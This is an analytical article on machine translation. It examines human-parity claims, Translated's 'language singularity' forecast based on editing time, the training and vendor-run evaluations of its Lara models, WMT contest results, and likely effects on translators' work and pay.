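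People in the industry disagreed about how close parity was, partly because they meant different things by it. Konstantin Dranch, co-founder of the MT consultancy Custom.MT, told Warner that it had already arrived in a few major languages, though not in Turkish. Olga Beregovaya, a vice president at the translation company Smartling, thought it was very close but wanted it redefined, because fluent and accurate systems still did badly with structured content and freely adapted advertising copy. She said that systems also still invented text and had trouble with words that have several meanings. Christopher Kurz, who runs translation management at the German firm ENERCON, thought parity was far off. He argued that readable output can still be wrong, that MT couldn't follow a client's style guide, and that it should meet the same standards as a human translator's work.

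Researchers had already argued about human parity in 2018, when a Microsoft team claimed it for Chinese-to-English translation. The team defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the quality scores of human and machine translations on a test set. Samuel Läubli and colleagues at the University of Zurich then had professional translators compare the human and machine versions, both as single sentences and as whole articles. The translators preferred the machine version 50% of the time when they saw single sentences, but 37% when they saw the whole article. MIT Technology Review gave the example of an app whose name human translators kept the same throughout an article, while a machine gave it several names, which a rater who sees one sentence at a time can't notice.

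Poibeau's *On “Human Parity” and “Super Human Performance” in Machine Translation Evaluation* (2022) adds that some tests used non-professional raters and source texts that were themselves translations. In the main contests, the texts were usually short news reports, which suit literal translation. In a 2019 test on agreements, even very good systems handled the terms so inconsistently that the results were practically useless.

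Trombetti's method avoids several of these faults. His evidence comes from professionals doing paid work on many kinds of text, who can correct an inconsistent name when they see one. ModernMT is right to contrast this evidence with earlier claims based on a few hundred news sentences.

Newer research supports his prediction about quality more than the 2018 dispute did. *REBEAL* (2026) concludes that the human reference translations in standard tests are no longer the best ones, and that automatic metrics don't detect this. This doesn't mean that MT handles everything. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of AI systems that grade translations, cites the 2025 report, subtitled "Time to stop evaluating on easy test sets", from the field's main annual contest. The contest's 2024 report described MT as "not solved yet". None of this research measures whether editing time has reached 1 second, a forecast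 that Trombetti repeated in 2026.

### Does MT predict what comes next in AI?

Trombetti told TNW that MT is "simply a good predictor of what is coming next in AI". His best example is the transformer, which Google's researchers first tested on translation in 2017 and OpenAI began using in its GPT models in 2018. The gap was about one year, not the many years TNW reports.

The example shows that translation research once produced a method of great general importance. One success chosen in hindsight isn't enough to make translation a reliable predictor of progress in AI, and Trombetti didn't specify which kind of progress should follow a given fall in TTE, or how soon. General progress in AI has also begun to improve translation. All 13 models in Merali's experiment were large language models, and those trained with more computing power were more useful for translation. In this case, progress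 in translation can still reflect general progress in AI, but as a result of it.

### From translation to general AI

The argument for a link between translation and AGI starts from the fact that translators often need to know things the text doesn't state. For example, to translate "The bottle would not go into the bag because it was too small" into French, a translator has to choose a gender for "it". The pronoun should be masculine because it refers to the bag (*sac*). If "small" is changed to "big", the pronoun should be feminine because it refers to the bottle (*bouteille*). Both sentences have the same grammar, so the translator has to know how bottles fit into bags. Jokes, contracts and medical advice need other kinds of knowledge. If every text can contain such a problem, a system that translates everything as well as a person must have a model of the world about as rich as a person's.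 Researchers call such problems "AI-complete", meaning that solving them fully would require solving AI as a whole.

Poibeau accepts that translation needs knowledge of the world, but argued in 2022 that this put human parity out of MT's reach. Trombetti infers from the improving results that machines are acquiring that knowledge. They disagree over whether good scores on ordinary texts show that a system has the understanding that the hardest texts require.

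The production records probably don't support the claim about general AI, which is the main weakness of the argument. The argument concerns perfect translation of everything, but time to edit (TTE) is an average over commercial jobs in six languages. Because the most demanding sentences are rare, the average can reach any given level while the system still fails on them.

Specialised translation systems are a more direct counterexample. Most of the engines in Zouhar and colleagues' study used a design that other researchers had reported as matching human quality on news, and those engines only translated between English and Czech. Sarti and colleagues used NLLB, a fairly small model that translates among 200 languages at what they call industry level. Neither system can plan a project or write a program on request. A system can therefore translate many texts nearly as well as professionals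 without the other abilities that AGI requires, so excellent translation isn't sufficient for AGI, though it may be necessary.

The company has described the link between translation and AGI with varying strength. According to its report, "many AI researchers" believe that solving translation is the closest thing to producing AGI. The press release calls the two "equivalent", and ModernMT calls translation a good proxy. None of them names the researchers. The report also states that machines "won't ever replace humans", which is hard to reconcile with AGI, a system that can do every intellectual task people can.

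### "Within seven years": the press coverage

"Singularity" usually means something much larger than good translation. Futurism describes it as a moment when AI starts to improve itself so rapidly that everything afterwards changes. Warner points out that Trombetti's version is closer to what others in his industry call human parity. Few readers of the headlines would have known this. *Popular Mechanics* announced "Humanity May Reach Singularity Within Just 7 Years, Trend Shows", and the games magazine *PC Gamer* went further with "Machine translation startup predicts humanity's impending obsolescence". Futurism doubted that one company's editing times could support a prediction about AI as a whole.

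Trombetti was more careful when TNW asked him for a date. He expected the singularity "within this decade, at least for the top 10 languages", and only for texts of average complexity. He said it had already happened in a few languages and subjects and might never come for some rare ones. Even this goes somewhat beyond the data, which covered six target languages. The larger claim came from Translated, not from the journalists. The company had put "singularity in AI" in the title of its report and stated in the press release that it had measured how fast the singularity was approaching.

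## Lara's test results and Trombetti's views on AI and work

In November 2024 Translated launched Lara, a large language model built only for translation. The company's 2022 argument relied on how long translators took to correct machine translations, but its published comparisons of Lara with rival systems rely mostly on translators' ratings of whether each translation is good enough to use.

Translated's page for the second version, *Introducing Lara V2*, described Lara as approaching the quality of top professional translators. Lara 3 followed on 30 July 2026, at first only for selected partners. Translated's *What's New?* (2026), a list of product updates, dates Lara 3's general release to 16 October. A slower version called Lara 3 Think came out a day later. It checks its translations against the client's glossary and style guide, which the company says nearly halves errors.

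### How Lara 3 learns

Earlier versions of Lara learned by imitation. The model saw a sentence with a professional translation and learned to reproduce that translation as closely as possible. But most sentences have several good translations. "The meeting has been postponed" can be *La riunione è stata rinviata* or *La riunione è stata posticipata* in Italian, and a model trained to match the first gets no credit for the second. Translated's *Introducing Lara 3* (2026) describes a new final phase of training that is meant to solve this problem:

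1. Lara first learns from professional translations, as before.
2. It then produces several translations of the same sentence, varying the wording, style and tone.
3. An automatic judge assesses each attempt, down to whether a particular word is right in its context. Translated built the judge from the reasoning and corrections of professional reviewers.
4. Training makes the choices that the judge approved more likely and the ones it marked as errors less likely. The cycle repeats millions of times.

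All of this happens before customers use the model. Lara also adapts to each customer during a job, as ModernMT did, but this doesn't change the underlying model.

Quality estimation software scores a translation without a reference translation to compare it with, and companies normally use it to check finished work. Trombetti said in the press release from Translated (2026) that quality estimation "should teach the model how to make a better translation".

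The method depends on how well the judge agrees with people, because the model learns whatever the judge rewards. *In the Blind* (2026) shows how badly automatic scores can fail. Its research team used automatic scores to choose among several models' translations, then entered the chosen ones in the 2026 contest of the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), the field's main annual competition. One of the scoring tools, MetricX, often rated small open translation models above the leading general-purpose ones. In those cases, human raters gave the team's entries an average of 69.8 out of 100, against 80.8 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro on the same texts. Where MetricX rated a leading model highest, the team was only about a point behind Gemini.

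Lara's judge may be much better than MetricX, since it draws on reviewers' corrections. People also rated the finished model, so they could have noticed if it had merely learned to score well with the judge. But Translated chose those raters from its own network, and the reviewers whose corrections shaped the judge probably came from there too. Lara may therefore have learned this group's preferences as well as general translation quality.

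### The company's blind ratings

Translated has tested Lara in nearly the same way since the first version. Three professional translators, all native speakers of the target language, review each translation without knowing which system produced it or what the other two think. A system gets a point if at least two of them consider its translation suitable for professional use. The company picks the raters with T-Rank, its ranking system for freelancers. The 2024 figures below come from Translated's *A Comprehensive Assessment of Lara's Translation Capabilities*, and the 2026 figures come from two other Translated publications, *The world's most reliable AI translator* and *Lara 3 Overview* (2026), a guide for corporate buyers.

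| | First Lara, 2024 | Lara 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| English sentences | 300 | 200 |
| Target languages | 9 | 21 |
| Lara | 65% | 82% |
| OpenAI | 54–58% (GPT-4o) | 80% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Anthropic | – | 80% (Claude Fable 5) |
| DeepL | 54–58% | 73% |
| Google Translate | 54–58% | 66% |

The rise from 65% to 82% doesn't measure Lara's improvement, because the texts and languages changed. The 2024 test used sentences from Translated's translation jobs in tourism, finance and technology. The 2026 scores seem to be for general texts, which the company took from the 2025 WMT contest. Translated also ran separate tests on business texts from its own data, and reports a clear lead for Lara in travel and leads of at least ten percentage points in technology and finance.

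Lara's lead over the two general-purpose models is small. With 200 sentences translated into 21 languages, each system would have 4,200 translations, so a lead of two percentage points is about 84 translations. If the translations were independent, chance alone could easily produce a gap of up to 1.7 points, and Lara's lead would just pass the usual test of statistical significance. But a sentence that is hard to translate into Spanish is often hard in Portuguese too, which makes the result less certain, although this is partly offset because every system translated the same sentences. Rounding adds more doubt, since the actual lead in the test could be anywhere from one to three points. Chance is unlikely to explain the larger leads over DeepL and Google.

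Translated also leaves some of its figures unexplained. It gives the total as about 16,800 translations, which fits four systems better than five, since five would have produced 21,000. In July it announced that Lara led in all 21 language pairs on its business texts. In its October release note, it reported that Lara came first in 20 pairs in a blind evaluation of 21 languages, but it didn't explain the change or name the language where Lara lost. If each language had 200 sentences, one percentage point would be only two sentences, so the order in a close pair could easily change.

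Lara's website also states that translators rated 82% of its output "perfect". A translation counted towards that figure if at least two of three translators judged it good enough for professional use. The 2026 test included no human translations, so it can't show how far Lara is from a professional translator.

Translated attributes Lara's larger lead in the business tests to its ability to adapt to a customer's terms, context and style. A general-purpose model can also follow a glossary or imitate examples if the user includes them in the request, and in 2024 Translated gave GPT-4o five example translations. The company didn't specify in either of its July announcements what the rivals received this time. If Lara had access to a customer's earlier translations and the others didn't, the tests show the value of that material as much as the quality of the model.

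Translated measured Lara as 23 times faster than Claude Fable 5, and Lara translated 3.75 times as many characters for the same money. Its cost advantage over GPT-5.6 Sol was only 13%. For a company that translates millions of product reviews, speed and price could matter more than two points of quality.

### What a seller's own test can show

The blind design is a strength because raters can't favour a system they can't identify. But the seller chooses the texts, the languages, the raters, the rivals' settings and which results to publish. DeepL also commissioned 48,000 blind tests with language experts in 16 language pairs, and reported that it won 94% of its head-to-head comparisons. In Translated's test, DeepL came fourth of five. Both results can be accurate, since the two companies tested different versions on different material, but a buyer can't use them to rank the products.

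Translated gives its customers much the same advice. The *Lara 3 Overview* warns against small samples, texts supplied by the vendor, and public test sets such as WMT's, since models may have been trained on those sets. It recommends at least 1,000 segments per language pair in one passage, and 100 to 250 for human review in another. It also asks buyers to treat its own comparisons with the same suspicion. It calls Lara 3 "independently evaluated", although Translated ran the evaluation.

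The company published Lara's translations of the WMT texts and a description of its method, so outsiders can check the translations, run the same sentences through other systems and hire their own raters. They can't do this for the business texts, where Lara's reported lead is largest.

### Results from the annual contest

Translated tested Lara 3 on texts from the WMT2025 contest, but it used its own raters and announced Lara 3 eight months after the contest had finished. Its statement that Lara 3 "tops the public WMT2025 benchmark" could therefore mislead readers into thinking that Lara won the contest. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that the official evaluation compared 60 systems in 30 language pairs and used human raters for half of the pairs.

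*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) ranks the entries in the 2026 contest with an AI judge. No system in its table is called Lara, but the table doesn't identify the developers of some entries, including two of the best, Wayfinder and Lumen, so we can't tell from it whether Lara took part.

The contest does show that the best systems score close together. *In the Blind* compares its team's entry with six leading ones, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the texts where the team had selected a GPT or Gemini translation, the average gaps imply that all six were within about three points of each other on a 100-point scale. The ranking can also depend on how scores are weighted. The team's entry came 13th of 44 when every segment counted equally, but 20th when every document did.

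Other research also suggests that small differences in translation ratings are unreliable. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) re-examined part of the 2024 contest, where the original ratings couldn't distinguish between seven of the eight systems. A more detailed rating method could distinguish between most of them, but different methods ranked them differently. *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) found low agreement among human raters, and between humans and AI models. Lara's two-point lead in one company's test is therefore weak evidence that it translates better than the best general-purpose models, but decent evidence that a specialised model can roughly match their quality while running much faster.

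### Errors per thousand words and time to edit

Translated also counts errors per thousand words (EPT). To test the first version of Lara, it had chats, customer reviews and product descriptions translated by Lara, by average translators from its network and by translators from the top 1%. The human translators worked without MT. Reviewers then marked the errors without knowing who or what had produced each translation. Unlike the 2026 ratings, this test compared Lara with human translators, but the company's account gives no sample size.

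The company reported 2.4 errors per thousand words for Lara in 2024. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier counts of about 50 for raw machine translation (MT) in 2022, and 10 for text that a top translator had corrected. The chart for the 2024 test includes typical MT systems, but its scale ends at 12. Those systems are unlikely to have improved from 50 errors to 12 or fewer in two years, so the texts or the rules for counting errors probably changed.

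The 2.4 figure also fits poorly with Lara's 65% approval rate from the same period. If sentences average 20 words, 2.4 errors per thousand words means one error in about 21 sentences, so at least 95% should have no errors. Yet raters rejected 35% of Lara's translations in the other test. Business texts may be harder than customer reviews, and a rater may reject a clumsy sentence that has no definite error. Either way, a low error count doesn't mean professionals would use the text as it is.

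Time to edit (TTE) reflects how long each error takes to find and fix, whereas an unweighted error count treats a missing comma and a misunderstood contract clause alike. TTE also includes reading time, which is one second per word at Translated's benchmark speed.

If a translator needs half a minute to fix each of Lara's 2.4 errors per thousand words, the fixes add 72 seconds, for a time to edit (TTE) of 1.07 seconds per word. By this calculation, Lara had almost reached the language singularity in 2024, at least for reviews and chats, but Trombetti still places it in the future. The likely explanation is that translators change much more than reviewers count as errors.

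Newer editing times would show whether the decline he described has continued. The *Lara 3 Overview* recommends TTE to buyers as a more practical measure than automatic scores, but it compares Lara with its rivals on approval, speed and cost instead. An updated version of the 2022 chart, using the same filters, would test his forecast much better than any of those comparisons.

### The forecast for 2027 or 2028

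In 2026 Trombetti predicted that MT would reach the language singularity in all major language pairs by 2027 or 2028. The date is close to the one projected by the straight line from 2022, but the claim is broader than his 2023 forecast, which covered the top ten languages. "All major language pairs" should include pairs without English, such as Chinese and Japanese, but both of Translated's rating tests covered only translation from English.

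The 2026 contest gives mixed support. According to *In the Blind*, human translations written from scratch ranked first among the 44 systems, whether the averages gave equal weight to documents or to segments. Machine translations corrected by people ranked second when documents counted equally but eighth when segments did, behind six of the competing systems. The best machines have therefore probably caught up with some professional work, but not with the best of it. This conclusion is tentative because human versions existed for only six of the 16 language pairs in the analysis, and raters didn't score every system on the same texts.

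Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 88.6 on text-only documents but 74.7 on those that came with video or screenshots. A forecast could therefore come true for ordinary written documents in 2028 while translations of film dialogue remain well below the predicted level.

An AI judge would have rated human translation differently. Kim and colleagues' judge ranked corrected machine translations first and human translations from scratch in the middle. They suggest that it may score text higher when it is polished or stays close to the structure of the original. If companies announce the singularity based on automatic scores, the result could partly reflect a similar bias.

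### Will there be more work for translators?

Trombetti argues that AI should assist translators and that cheaper translation will create more work for them. He expects demand for human translation to grow tenfold and demand for machine translation a hundredfold. He also expects translators to become cultural mediators, who adapt a text to another culture as well as another language.

Part of this is plausible, because much of what MT translates would otherwise stay untranslated, since nobody would pay a person to do it. Translated's project with the Vatican to offer Mass in 60 languages is an example. Hiring 60 interpreters for every service would rarely be practical. Such uses can make MT grow very quickly without taking existing work from anyone, but they don't necessarily create paid work for translators either.

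A tenfold increase is also far more than the growth Translated has reported. Its 2022 analysis used a growth rate of 6.2% a year for translated words. At that rate, tenfold growth would take about 38 years and hundredfold growth about 77. To grow tenfold in ten years, demand would have to rise by about 26% a year.

More words don't necessarily mean more hours of work. Between 2015 and 2022, growth of 6.2% a year would have produced 52% more words, while Translated's average editing time per word fell by 43%. Total editing time would therefore have fallen by 13%. This is a rough calculation, because the two figures may not cover the same texts and translators do other work besides post-editing. But it shows that Trombetti's optimism depends on demand growing faster than the editing time per word falls. If that time halves again, from 2 seconds to 1, the number of words that people edit must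 double to keep the hours the same.

If demand for human translation grows tenfold, that condition is easily met, because translators would have five times as many hours of work even if editing times halved. Their incomes would still depend on their rates. Many clients pay by the word, and if they cut the rate by a larger percentage than editing time falls, a translator earns less per hour despite having plenty of work.

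The two forecasts are also in tension, because the closer MT comes to professional quality, the less reason a client has to pay someone to check it. Trombetti says the work will change, and Translated's own instructions partly support this. They require human review for legal and regulated texts, and describe a process in which Lara takes over repeated corrections so that translators can concentrate on ambiguity and nuance. That work is probably more interesting, but it could also be a much smaller share of each job.

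Translators also help improve the system that reduces their editing. Their corrections adapt Lara to each client, and reviewers' corrections shaped the judge that trained Lara 3. In the July press release, Translated promises that customers can choose how it uses their data and that they own their texts, translation memories and finished translations. It mentions no similar rights for the translators whose corrections give that data much of its value.

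Trombetti believes that wealth will come from energy rather than working time. This makes sense if AI can do most work, because output would then depend more on the electricity to run it than on the hours people work. But it is hard to reconcile with his reassurance to translators, who sell their time for a living. The gains would go first to the owners of the power supply and computers, and freelancers would share in them only through lower prices, new kinds of work or redistribution.
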